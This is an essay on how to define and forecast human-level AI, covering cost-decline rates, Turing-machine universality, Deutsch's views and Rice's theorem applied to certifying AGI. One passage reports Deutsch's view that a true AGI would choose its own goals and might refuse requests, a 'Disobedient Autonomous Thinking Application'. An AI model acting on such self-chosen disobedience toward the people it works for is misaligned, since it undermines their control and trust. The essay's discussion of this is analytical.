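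If the thesis is true, a definition that allows only digital computers doesn't rule out any ability, because they could in principle simulate a brain or any other kind of machine. The restriction would affect only speed and cost. If the thesis is false, some other kind of machine might do things that no digital computer can. Human-level AI could still run on digital computers, as long as human abilities don't depend on physics that such computers can't simulate.

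The physicist Roger Penrose argues that mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed program can prove, and concludes that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. In the comments on The Brains Blog's *The Unexplained Intellect*, a reader recalls an illustration from Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, in which a particle passing between two magnets might swerve left or right depending on whether some Turing machine eventually stops. Such a universe would be deterministic, but no program could predict it in general.

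McCarthy replied that people solve problems in areas where no general method exists, but they can't guarantee to solve every such problem either. Turing had made a similar point in 1950. Logicians have proved that any given machine must fail on some questions, but nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and people often give wrong answers too. AI-generated proofs, such as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations that Genewein and colleagues mention, also make Penrose's theory less relevant to a forecast. They suggest that a machine can do original mathematics without the physics Penrose proposes, though they don't refute that physics.

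Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can obtain the model needed to simulate a brain, whatever the hardware. They accept that the brain is physical, but they consider the physical thesis a conjecture that would be of little use even if it were true. Simulating a system requires its equations and its starting state. They estimate that for a brain this would mean the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, together with everything around it.

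Landgrebe and Smith also argue that human behaviour is "non-ergodic", which means that a single history can't be predicted from averages over many cases. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% per round, but a few very lucky players account for that growth. One win and one loss multiply a player's money by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so after 50 wins and 50 losses the player has about half of one percent of the original stake. Similarly, they think a system trained on past behaviour will fail because the situations it meets later won't follow the same distribution as its training data.

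Their objection to copying a brain particle by particle is convincing, but human-level AI may not require such a copy, just as engineers built aircraft without simulating a bird. The argument about training is harder to reconcile with the recent near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, because a model that works out the rules while it plays doesn't need to have seen the same game before. In any case, a different computer wouldn't answer their objection, which applies to anything that runs a mathematical model.

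### Would living tissue count as artificial?

Living neurons can be used for computing without anyone writing a model of them. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish had improved at a simulated game of Pong, in which electrodes signalled the ball's position. This is nowhere near human-level AI, but if someone eventually grew tissue that could do an accountant's job, forecasters would have to decide whether to count it.

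The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* takes "artificial" to mean "made, not grown", which would exclude the tissue. Turing's remark about the skin cell supports the same conclusion. The distinction is unclear for a hybrid, since a company would grow the neurons but make the electrodes, chip and training programme.

Whether a system runs on a computer or on living tissue might not matter to an employer, but it would matter to anyone forecasting the economic effects. A company can copy a trained program onto thousands of computers, whereas it would have to grow and train each new piece of tissue. Gubrud argued that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, partly because copying would be easy. A device-neutral definition therefore includes machines with very different consequences. A forecast could state whether living tissue counts, or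 require that the system be available in large numbers.

### At any cost, or at human cost?

The resource budget will probably affect forecasts sooner than cultured neurons will. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost and speed from AI that can replace a human because it is as cheap and works in the same situations. "Human-level at any cost" suits questions about how the public will react, or whether an AI might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction. "Human-level at human cost" suits questions about jobs, rapid economic growth, and whether legitimate AI development could speed itself up.

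The delay between the two depends on how quickly costs fall. If a system costs $X$ times as much as a person and its cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it will match the cost of a person after

$$t = \frac{\ln X}{\ln r} \text{ years}.$$

Estimates of $r$ vary because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49% a year. Genewein and colleagues combine hardware improvements of about 1.5 times a year with software that needs about a third as much computation each year. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 4.5 a year, and Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year.

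Prices have fallen even faster, partly because companies compete and have learned to serve their models more efficiently. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls fivefold to tenfold a year, and cites other estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the benchmark and the level. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year.

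The table applies these rates to a system that starts out 1,000 times too expensive.

| What gets cheaper | Yearly factor | Years until the system costs the same as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 17.3 |
| Computing for a fixed task (Genewein and colleagues) | 4 | 5.0 |
| Fixed performance, slow estimate (*The Price of Progress*) | 5 | 4.3 |
| Fixed performance, fast estimate (*The Price of Progress*) | 10 | 3.0 |
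| A fixed benchmark score (Roodman) | 13 | 2.7 |

If the person costs $60 an hour, the system starts at $60,000. If costs fall fourfold a year, it costs $15,000 after one year, $938 after three and $59 after five. If they fall thirteenfold a year, it costs $27 after three years.

The cost of using AI to answer the questions on an individual test can fall even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that, in January 2025, could answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well at about 0.04 cents per question, roughly 750 times less.

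These rates may not apply to the first human-level system. They come mostly from short questions with definite answers, and it may be harder to make a cheap version of a system that can manage a project for months. AI Impacts also points out that an early system may be very slow, and a lower price does little for someone who needs an answer quickly. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced AI may need much more computing power. They also expect that in fields such as cyber-defence, cheaper AI could lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it.

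### Definitions with limits built in

Surveys since 2016 have included cost in the definition of HLMI by requiring machines to work more cheaply than people. Some theorists go further and include limited resources in the definition of intelligence itself.

In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a "bounded optimal" program as the one that does best on a particular machine. In symbols, for a machine $M$ and a set of environments $E$, it is

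$$\ell^* = \underset{\ell \in L_M}{\arg\max}\; V(\ell, M, E),$$

where $L_M$ contains every program that can run on the machine and $V$ is how well a program is expected to do. A mail sorter shows why the machine has to be part of the definition. Suppose one letter arrives every second. A careful program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes three seconds, while a quick one reads 90% correctly in half a second. The careful program has time for only a third of the letters, so it sorts 33% correctly and the quick program sorts 90%. On a computer three times as fast, the careful program keeps up and wins.

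Russell and Subramanian knew that this makes the answer depend on small differences in speed, so they also proposed a looser standard. Under it, a program need only match the best one when given a machine faster by some fixed factor, and only in sufficiently complex environments. But neither standard defines human level. The best possible program for a pocket calculator is bounded optimal but could not run a company. A forecaster would still need to specify how well the program must do.

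In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A doctor in an emergency, for example, has to act before all the test results are in, and then learn from what happens. A conventional sorting program doesn't face this difficulty because it already has the right procedure, and Wang notes that most people would not call it intelligent. AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's measure, does not seem to meet Wang's definition either, because it relies on unlimited computing power.

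Unlike exam scores, Wang's definition reflects the fact that people almost always work with too little time and information. But every physical machine has limited resources, so requiring limited resources doesn't establish how limited they must be. The definition also sets no threshold for human-level intelligence. Wang treats intelligence as a matter of degree and wants a definition that doesn't depend on specifically human properties.

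Bennett builds on Wang's idea and objects to treating intelligence as a property of software. If $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the hardware and $f_3$ the environment, including the people who judge success, then the result is

$$f_3(f_2(f_1)).$$

A change to the hardware or the judges can change the result even if the software stays the same. Bennett calls the belief in a separate software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought the pineal gland connected the mind to the body. He proposes comparing whole systems instead. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. Using less energy and learning from fewer examples also count. On this view, an AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

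The criticism is correct for any task with a deadline or an energy limit, such as sorting the mail. It matters less when only the answers count, because a program without randomness gives the same answers on any digital computer with enough time and memory. This is why Turing thought his restriction was mild.

Bennett's comparison also leaves many pairs of systems unranked. GPT-6 Astra can write programs that most people can't, and most people can cook a meal, so neither can do everything the other can. To count as human-level by this standard, a machine would need to complete every task on the human's list, as the strict definition requires, which implies the same late date.

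### How a forecast inherits assumptions about hardware

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the organisation for which Karnofsky defined transformative AI, wrote a report that became known as "biological anchors". It forecast when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative system. The method needs an estimate of the computation required and a prediction of how quickly it will become affordable. In simplified form, the forecast is the first year $t$ in which

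$$\frac{C \cdot a(t)}{h(t)} \le B(t),$$

where $C$ is the number of operations that training would take with the methods of 2020, $a(t)$ is the fraction still needed after improvements in software, $h(t)$ is how many operations a dollar buys, and $B(t)$ is the largest amount anyone will spend.

The anchors are comparisons that suggest values for $C$. If a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations per second, it does $10^{24}$ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. This was the lowest anchor. The highest, about $10^{41}$, was an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution. Others lay in between and were based on training neural networks. In 2022, Google's language model PaLM used more operations than the lowest anchor without transforming the world, but Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

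Combining the anchors gave a median date of around 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 in 2022. The forecast may still be right, but progress since 2020 has been much faster than the report assumed.

| | Assumption in 2020 | Genewein and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | double every 2.5 years | grow 1.5 times a year |
| Computation needed for the same result | halves every 2 to 3 years | falls to a third every year |
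| Combined gain over six years | 21 to 42 times | about 8,300 times |

At the rates in the last column, a dollar would now buy 200 to 400 times as much as the report forecast. Most of the difference comes from software. The estimate of a threefold yearly improvement is uncertain and comes from particular benchmarks, but even half that gain would greatly exceed the report's assumption.

The same rates determine how much the choice of anchor matters. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of $10^{17}$. If spending stayed constant, closing that gap would take 63 to 77 years at the rates assumed in 2020 but only 26 years at the newer ones. Uncertainty about how much computation evolution used therefore matters less to a forecast if progress is fast.

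Cotra's method also assumes that people will train neural networks on digital chips, and that the price of those chips will follow a fairly smooth trend. A new type of chip that was much cheaper to run could bring the forecast date forward without any change in the definition of transformative AI, and a shortage of chips or electricity could delay it. Forecasters who copy the date without the assumptions won't know to revise it if either happens.

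### What to leave open and what to specify

Wang judges definitions by four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. A definition that doesn't specify the hardware does well on similarity and simplicity, because few people who talk about human-level AI mean a particular kind of chip. It also needs no revision when the hardware changes. Restricting the definition to particular hardware makes sense only if the forecast is about that hardware, such as when someone wants to know whether language models on graphics chips will be enough to reach human-level AI.

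A definition that leaves the computing budget open is riskier. With unlimited computing power, a brute-force approximation of AIXI might eventually do well at almost anything, but that wouldn't help us predict when people will have a useful machine. "At any cost" should therefore mean a cost that some company or government could pay.

Money is usually the best unit for the budget. A limit on the number of operations would become outdated as software improved, and it wouldn't apply naturally to analogue machines or neurons. A limit on energy could exclude useful systems for no good reason. The brain uses about 20 watts, but a machine that used 100 times as much would consume only about $7 of electricity a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than a day's wages. However, if AI lowers people's wages, a budget based on those wages shrinks and the human standard becomes harder to match.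 Using the wages of a stated year avoids this problem.

The exact cost limit matters little when costs fall quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a human worker. AI would meet this limit 1.2 years earlier than it would match the cost of a human worker if costs fall fourfold a year, and about seven months earlier if they fall thirteenfold. These differences are small compared with the decades between forecasts.

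Physical work may be different, because a robot needs motors, joints and batteries as well as a program. If the cost of robots fell by only 10% a year, a robot five times too expensive would take 15 years to become competitive, and one 1,000 times too expensive would take 66. A stated budget is therefore much more necessary in a definition that includes manual work than in one limited to office work.

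## What would follow if the target resembled a Turing machine rather than a human mind?

Most definitions of human-level AI describe something like a colleague, whose skills a tester can compare with a person's. A universal Turing machine has no skills to compare until someone programs it. A forecaster whose target is more like this machine is predicting a different kind of event, and the word "level" may not fit it.

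### How Turing turned a clerk into a machine

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) set out to prove that no mechanical method can decide, for every formula of logic, whether it is provable. He first needed an exact account of what a mechanical method is, which he got by analysing how a clerk calculates.

Turing broke the clerk's work into steps too simple to divide further. The clerk can take in only a few symbols at a time. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so the clerk has to compare them digit by digit. The clerk also has a limited number of "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. In one step the clerk changes at most one symbol or looks at a nearby square of the paper, and may also enter a new state of mind. The symbols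 in view and the current state of mind determine what the clerk does next. A machine with one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind can therefore do the same calculation.

Turing then showed how to replace the state of mind with a written note. He imagined a clerk who does one step at each sitting, then leaves and forgets it. Before leaving, the clerk writes a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. A different clerk could take over each time, because the note and the symbols on the paper contain everything needed to continue.

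Turing's description of a clerk includes the symbols, the rules and the limits on attention, but leaves out mistakes, boredom and the reason anyone wanted the answer. It also assumes that the clerk already has a method. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing argued that his machines could do anything a person can do by following a definite method. But someone had to invent long division before clerks could follow it. Inventing methods may also be a kind of calculation, but we can't derive a program for it from his description of the clerk.

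### What the comparison could mean

People who compare AI with a Turing machine may have any of these targets in mind:

- a threshold, where a machine that could do only a fixed list of jobs gives way to one that can do any job of a certain kind;
- a general device with no purpose of its own, which is useful only once someone has programmed it;
- an ideal that no physical machine fully meets, because none has an endless tape. AIXI is an ideal of this sort too.

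For ordinary computers, the date of success depends on how the target is defined. If the target is general-purpose programmability, computers reached it in the 1940s. If it is doing particular jobs, each job has its own date, such as the 1950s for payroll and 1997 for beating the world chess champion. If it is the ideal Turing machine, with unlimited memory, computers will never reach it, because every computer's memory is finite.

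### Deutsch's jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch, who wrote the first full treatment of universal quantum computers, is the best-known defender of a threshold. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, he argued that AGI must be possible because of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical object, and so could simulate a brain.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that people could think anything an AGI could, because any universal computer can do what any other can. Only speed and memory would differ, and technology could make those equal. Deutsch therefore rejects the idea that people might be to AGIs as insects are to people.

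David Deutsch's 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, describes people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He guesses that AI will become one too, in a single jump from something much less powerful, and number systems provide a precedent. A system like Roman numerals becomes unworkable for large numbers because it needs a separate symbol for each size of number. A small change in the rules, letting a digit's position determine its value, makes it possible to write every whole number with just ten digits.

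If Deutsch is right, AI systems do not approach general intelligence by degrees. He sees no reason to think a chatbot that fools its judges for longer is closer to being a person. A chess program, however strong, only searches for winning moves, whereas an AGI could also decide mid-game to aim for an interesting position, or give up and invent another game.

### ENIAC and the models of 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed. They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a 1945 American computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but its programs could include loops and conditional instructions, so it could do many kinds of job that earlier machines, such as the differential analyser, could not. People now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and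 Norvig predict that decades from now people will likewise see the 2023 models as the first AGIs.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's evidence is the range of things the 2023 models could do. An older program such as MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections, could do only the job its engineers had planned. The 2023 models covered almost any topic in dozens of languages, and some handled images as well as text. They could also pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider this ability especially important because it extends a model's range to anything a user can describe.

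A week later, Marcus (2023) replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, written with the computer scientist Ernie Davis. They accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of lowering the standard for AGI, and said that Legg had agreed when they asked him. The models couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had also claimed that the most important parts of AGI already existed. Marcus and Davis objected that nobody can know which parts are the most important before someone has built an AGI, an objection that doesn't depend on what the models of the day could do.

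This objection exposes a weakness in the analogy. ENIAC seems like the first of its kind because later computers have the same sort of generality. If AGI turns out to need a different principle, the 2023 models will look more like the differential analyser. Progress since then favours Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, because successors of those models have done original mathematics and learned unfamiliar games. But developers have also added a good deal to the models, for example by training them to reason at length before they answer. A historian could reasonably choose a later model as the first AGI, or conclude that none has qualified so far.

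Marcus and Davis also point out that technologies often have more uses than their designers intended. Graphics chips now train neural networks and mine cryptocurrencies, but nobody calls them AGI. Nobody calls ENIAC AGI either. The analogy shows that a machine can be general long before it is good at anything, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig still need a separate argument that a language model's kind of generality amounts to intelligence.

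### Is there a threshold at all?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also say that general intelligence is continuous, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold. They cite work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo on why abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly as models grow. As with a job made up of ten tasks, the probabilities multiply, so a model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently, gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

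| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A grader who marks only whole answers will see the ability rise sharply near the end, while one who gives credit for each digit will see steady progress.

ENIAC suggests a partial solution. Apart from the limits of its memory, a machine is either universal or not, while its speed and reliability are matters of degree. Generality in AI might also be a yes-or-no property, but the threshold that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe is performing "competently" on unfamiliar tasks, and competence is a matter of degree. One can check whether a machine like ENIAC has loops and conditional instructions, but their article identifies no comparable feature to check for in an AI system.

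Deutsch's threshold has a similar problem, since it seems possible for an explainer to be good at some kinds of explanation and hopeless at others. Most people can explain why a car won't start, but very few could have come up with general relativity, and many struggle to follow it. Deutsch can reply that everyone could succeed with enough time, memory and interest, but nobody can test that. Number systems jump to universality because a rule about position works for every number, and nobody has identified a rule that does the same for explanations.

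### Universality is cheap

A machine can be universal in Turing's sense with very few rules. One universal Turing machine has 15 states and two symbols, so its table of rules has at most 30 entries. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses this machine to prove that language models are also universal.

Lewandowski and colleagues converted a universal Turing machine into 1,857 rules for extending a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end, and moves forward by one. The string takes the place of the machine's tape. A language model that gives the right output for every rule can therefore carry out any calculation, if other software keeps feeding it the next two symbols. Lewandowski and colleagues found a prompt that makes Meta's Llama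 4 follow all 1,857 rules correctly. An earlier paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), had done the same for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2,027 rules.

The method also works on untrained language models. Lewandowski and colleagues took networks with random, fixed settings and searched for a code that translates the symbols into inputs the network processes correctly. They found one for networks above a certain size, which depended on the type of network. Untrained networks respond to ordinary language with gibberish, so universality can't be what makes a trained model useful. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds "programmability" rather than computing power: people can get a trained model to do what they want by asking in ordinary language.

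Whether a working AI system is universal depends heavily on its harness, the software that decides what the model sees when there is too much text to read at once. *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) compares several methods for deciding this. The table also includes the method of Lewandowski and colleagues.

| What happens when the text gets too long | Memory the whole system can use |
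|---|---|
| The model replaces earlier text with a summary | a fixed amount |
| The model adds one token at the end for each one it leaves behind | in proportion to the length of the input |
| The model sometimes adds two tokens for each one it leaves behind | unlimited, so the system can be universal |
| The software can run Python programs | unlimited, so the system is universal |

Only 14 of the 1,857 rules add two symbols, but without them the string could never grow, and the system would not be universal. A chatbot that can run Python is universal whatever model it uses, because Python is already universal. If universality were the test for AGI, any such chatbot would pass, however bad its answers were.

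A model that is universal in theory can also be poor at simulating Turing machines in practice. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, asked four leading models to simulate 116 randomly generated Turing machines by reasoning step by step. Accuracy fell as the number of transitions in the machines rose, though some models did notably better than others. Small errors add up, as they do in other long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently, will complete 5,000 steps without a mistake in fewer than 1% of attempts. The proof for Llama 4 avoids this problem because the researchers removed the randomness from the model's output and checked every rule, so each step always gives the correct answer.

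### Finite memory and borrowed programs

No physical machine is strictly universal, because its memory is finite. ENIAC's working memory held only twenty ten-digit numbers. The usual reply is that memory can be added as needed, which is also true of people, since a clerk with enough paper can follow any program. Universality therefore guarantees little about speed or understanding. A person doing GPT-3's calculations by hand, at one operation every ten seconds without sleeping, would take about 110,000 years to produce a single token, and could do so without knowing the language GPT-3 was writing in.

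The example also raises a doubt about Deutsch's claim that people can think anything an AGI can. Faster tools would let the person finish the calculation, but the person might still not understand the result. If a computer does the work and nobody can follow its explanation, it seems odd to say that people can think that thought. Deutsch could answer that technology might one day expand the brain itself, but then his claim would be about people with expanded brains rather than people today.

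Deutsch distinguishes running programs from creating explanations. In *Creative blocks* he says that what distinguishes brains from all other physical systems cannot be specified the way people specify other programs. On his view, universality proves that a program for AGI exists and that an ordinary computer could run it, but it doesn't help anyone find that program.

So computers have already met the literal version of the target. Whatever forecasters are still waiting for must lie in the programs, or in how a machine gets them.

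### What replaces "level"

A computing device is either universal or not, and universal devices also have a speed, a memory size and a set of available programs. The programs matter most to users. These devices are all universal apart from their limited memory, but they differ enormously in how much preparation a new job takes.

| Machine | How someone gives it a new job |
|---|---|
| ENIAC in 1945 | by resetting switches and cables, which could take days |
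| 1985 home computer | by writing a program |
| Untrained language model | by searching for a code that it happens to process correctly |
| Trained language model | by writing a prompt |
| Person with pencil and paper | by explaining the job |

People can measure and forecast how much preparation it takes to automate a job. Suppose a programmer needs 100 hours to automate a job that takes a worker one hour. Ignoring the cost of running the program, automation saves time only if the job comes up more than 100 times. If a six-minute explanation is enough, automation saves time the first time the job comes up. Much human work consists of jobs that never recur in exactly the same form, so the fall from 100 hours to six minutes could matter far more than universality did.

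A threshold can also pass without much effect if the first machine to cross it is slow. Imagine a system that can do everything a person can, but a million times more slowly. An hour's task would take it

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}}{8{,}766 \text{ hours per year}} \approx 114 \text{ years}.$$

Suppose a machine met the definition of human-level AI but ran about a million times slower than a person. If its speed quadrupled every year, about the rate at which computing for a fixed task gets cheaper, it would take ten years to catch up, and for most of that time it would have no economic importance.

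Deutsch's account of human history contains a much longer delay. He thinks our ancestors could create explanations before anatomically modern humans appeared, but produced almost no innovations for hundreds of thousands of years. In his view, early people used their creativity to imitate one another faithfully, and their cultures suppressed new ideas. This account is speculative, but if it is right, the only known jump to universal explanation had little visible effect for most of the time since it happened, and forecasters shouldn't assume that an AI that made the same jump would transform the economy straight away.

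### Goals do not come with universality

Turing's machine has no counterpart to the wants that people often assume a human-like AI will have, because Turing modelled it on a clerk doing calculations and left out the clerk's reasons for calculating. Even the "choice machines" his paper mentions cannot continue past certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. A universal machine can run a program that pursues a goal or one that only adds numbers.

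Deutsch treats choosing its own goals as the defining feature of AGI. He quotes an old joke from introductions to computing that calls the computer a Totally Obedient Moron, and says AGI would be the opposite, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". It would decide for itself what to work on and might refuse requests.

These two targets would need different forecasts. A company that wants its invoices processed needs an obedient general device and would have little use for one that pursued its own aims. A forecast about jobs could therefore come true without anything that Deutsch would call AGI. A forecast about machines that pursue their own aims needs evidence about how developers train and use them, because universality has no bearing on it.

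### Would anyone notice at the time?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect recognition to take decades, and the history of computing supports them on this point. Konrad Zuse finished the Z3, a calculating machine with no conditional instructions, in Berlin in 1941. In 1998 the computer scientist Raúl Rojas showed that, with an impractical trick and enough memory, even the Z3 could do any calculation. If a machine only has to be universal in principle, his result moved the date of the first universal computer back by four years, more than half a century after Zuse finished the Z3.

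Bets on when AI will cross a threshold are hard to settle if people recognize the crossing only years later. Suppose historians in 2050 agree that the first AGI appeared in 2023, but experts in 2030 did not yet think so. A forecaster who said in 2022 that AGI would arrive within two years was right, but would have lost a bet settled by expert opinion in 2030. Whoever writes the question has to specify whether it is about when AGI arrives or when people agree that it has.

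Deutsch doubts that tests will help. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he writes that an AGI, unlike every present-day program, has no fixed criterion for what counts as a successful output. An AGI could also decline to take the test. Testing for disobedience is paradoxical, because a pupil who follows the instructions in a disobedience exam has arguably failed it. *AGI and the beginning of infinity*, an essay on his ideas, gives another of his reasons, which is that an observer can't tell from a program's answers how much of the knowledge in them came from the program and how much from its makers.

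The last of these reasons is weaker than when Deutsch gave it in 2011. When an AI system proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, its makers can't have put the proof in, though they may still have supplied the problem, the techniques and the decision to work on it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he now places the difference here. He says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations.

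Even so, Deutsch accepted one proposed test. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked him whether he would be convinced by a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that he would. A forecaster could use this test to settle a question with "yes" but never with "no". Passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failing would mean very little, since no human has solved quantum gravity either.

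### Rice's theorem

Deutsch's objections concern what an AGI would be like, but another argument, from the mathematics of programs, would apply even to a completely obedient machine. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem covers only what a program does. A checker can easily tell whether a Turing machine has more than 100 states, since that is a fact about its description.

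A simple property, "adds any two numbers correctly", shows how the proof works. Suppose someone has a perfect checker for it. Take any program $P$ and build a new program $Q$ that does the following:

1. It runs $P$ and ignores the result.
2. If $P$ ever stops, it adds the two numbers it was given.

$Q$ adds correctly if $P$ stops, and never gives an answer if $P$ runs forever. Testing whether $Q$ adds correctly would therefore reveal whether $P$ stops. No program can do that for every $P$, so the perfect checker can't exist. The same argument rules out a perfect checker for whether a program does everything a person can do.

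### Generality relative to tasks and budget

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies this result to AGI. The paper begins with a definition, written

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B),$$

which means that agent $A$ counts as an AGI relative to a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, the frequency $\mu$ with which each task comes up, a way of scoring performance $\Pi$, and a budget $B$ for computation, memory, time and so on. There are nine requirements, which include learning new tasks quickly, combining skills, and knowing how likely one is to succeed. The requirement of breadth is

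$$\Pr(\text{score} \ge \theta) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If $\theta$ is the pass mark and $\delta$ is 5%, the agent must pass at least 95% of tasks drawn at random.

A system can therefore be an AGI for one mixture of tasks but not for another. Suppose a system passes 97% of tasks. If 4% of the mixture is then replaced by a task it always fails, its pass rate falls to $0.96 \times 0.97 \approx 93\%$, which is too low to count as an AGI. The theorem in the paper guarantees failure only when the change is larger than $\delta$, so it doesn't establish Majumdar's conclusion that arbitrarily small changes in the mixture can make a system lose its status. A system that passed every task in the original mixture would still pass 96% after the same 4% replacement, and would keep its status.

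Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors unless they specify the tasks and the method of evaluation. Specifying these is good advice, and the better forecasting questions, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, already include both. But "category error" is too strong for claims that are true on any reasonable choice of tasks, such as that no AGI existed in 1960.

Majumdar also dismisses "human-level" as a sociological comparison that can't serve as a theoretical definition, because people differ and there is no standard list of tasks. That may make the term unusable in a mathematical theory, but a forecast about human jobs has to compare AI with people, and it can do so if it specifies which people and which jobs.

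### Can anyone certify an AGI?

Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can certify AGI with complete accuracy. Rice's theorem applies because whether an agent meets the definition depends only on its behaviour, and some agents meet it while others don't. An AI system therefore couldn't reliably certify itself or an improved successor either.

However, the budget in Majumdar's definition weakens this argument, because Rice's theorem relies on programs that may run forever. If $Q$ has an hour to add two numbers and spends it all running $P$, a tester can record a failure when the hour ends, without knowing whether $P$ would ever have stopped. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit for each, the tester could in principle run them all. The theorem applies again only if the tasks, and the time allowed for them, can grow without limit.

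*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes the corresponding point about safety, that if a system always stops within a set time, people can in principle verify its properties, though perhaps not in any practical amount of time. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the properties of one fixed, finite system are decidable but may take far too much computation to check. If each task is described by 100 yes-or-no facts, there are $2^{100}$ possible tasks, and testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The main obstacle to checking a real system completely is therefore the number of cases.

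Rice's theorem also rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, so people may still be able to establish things about a particular one. Turing made a similar observation in 1936 about a sequence of digits that no machine can compute. As far as he knew, people might be able to work out any given number of its digits, but they would keep needing essentially new methods to get further. Someone might likewise produce convincing evidence that one AI system is general, using methods that don't work for the next one. Employers, too, hire people without an infallible procedure for certifying them.

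### What testing can still show

Once the tasks, their frequencies, the scoring and the budget are settled, ordinary statistics can do most of the work. If a system fails 1% of tasks, its chance of passing 300 randomly chosen ones in a row is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%.$$

A run of 300 consecutive passes is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 are needed to show that it is below 0.1%. Tests like these provide little evidence about very rare failures and none about tasks the tester left out. Majumdar proves that no finite test can establish a system's failure rate for every possible mixture of tasks, but a forecaster needs an answer for only one mixture.

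The tasks also need to be new to the system. Majumdar gives a limit on how far a system's average score on $n$ tasks it has learned from can be expected to differ from its average on all tasks of that kind:

$$\text{expected gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}},$$

where scores run from 0 to 1 and $I$ measures how much the system has retained about those particular tasks, in units of about 1.44 bits. If $n$ is 10,000 and $I$ is 50, the expected gap is at most 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the system has retained nothing about them, $I$ is zero and so is the expected gap. This is the mathematical case for keeping test questions secret.

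A test result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself, and the same reasoning applies to other properties of behaviour, including generality. An AI system that keeps learning while in use may get better or worse at tasks it has already passed, so the tester has to sample them again.
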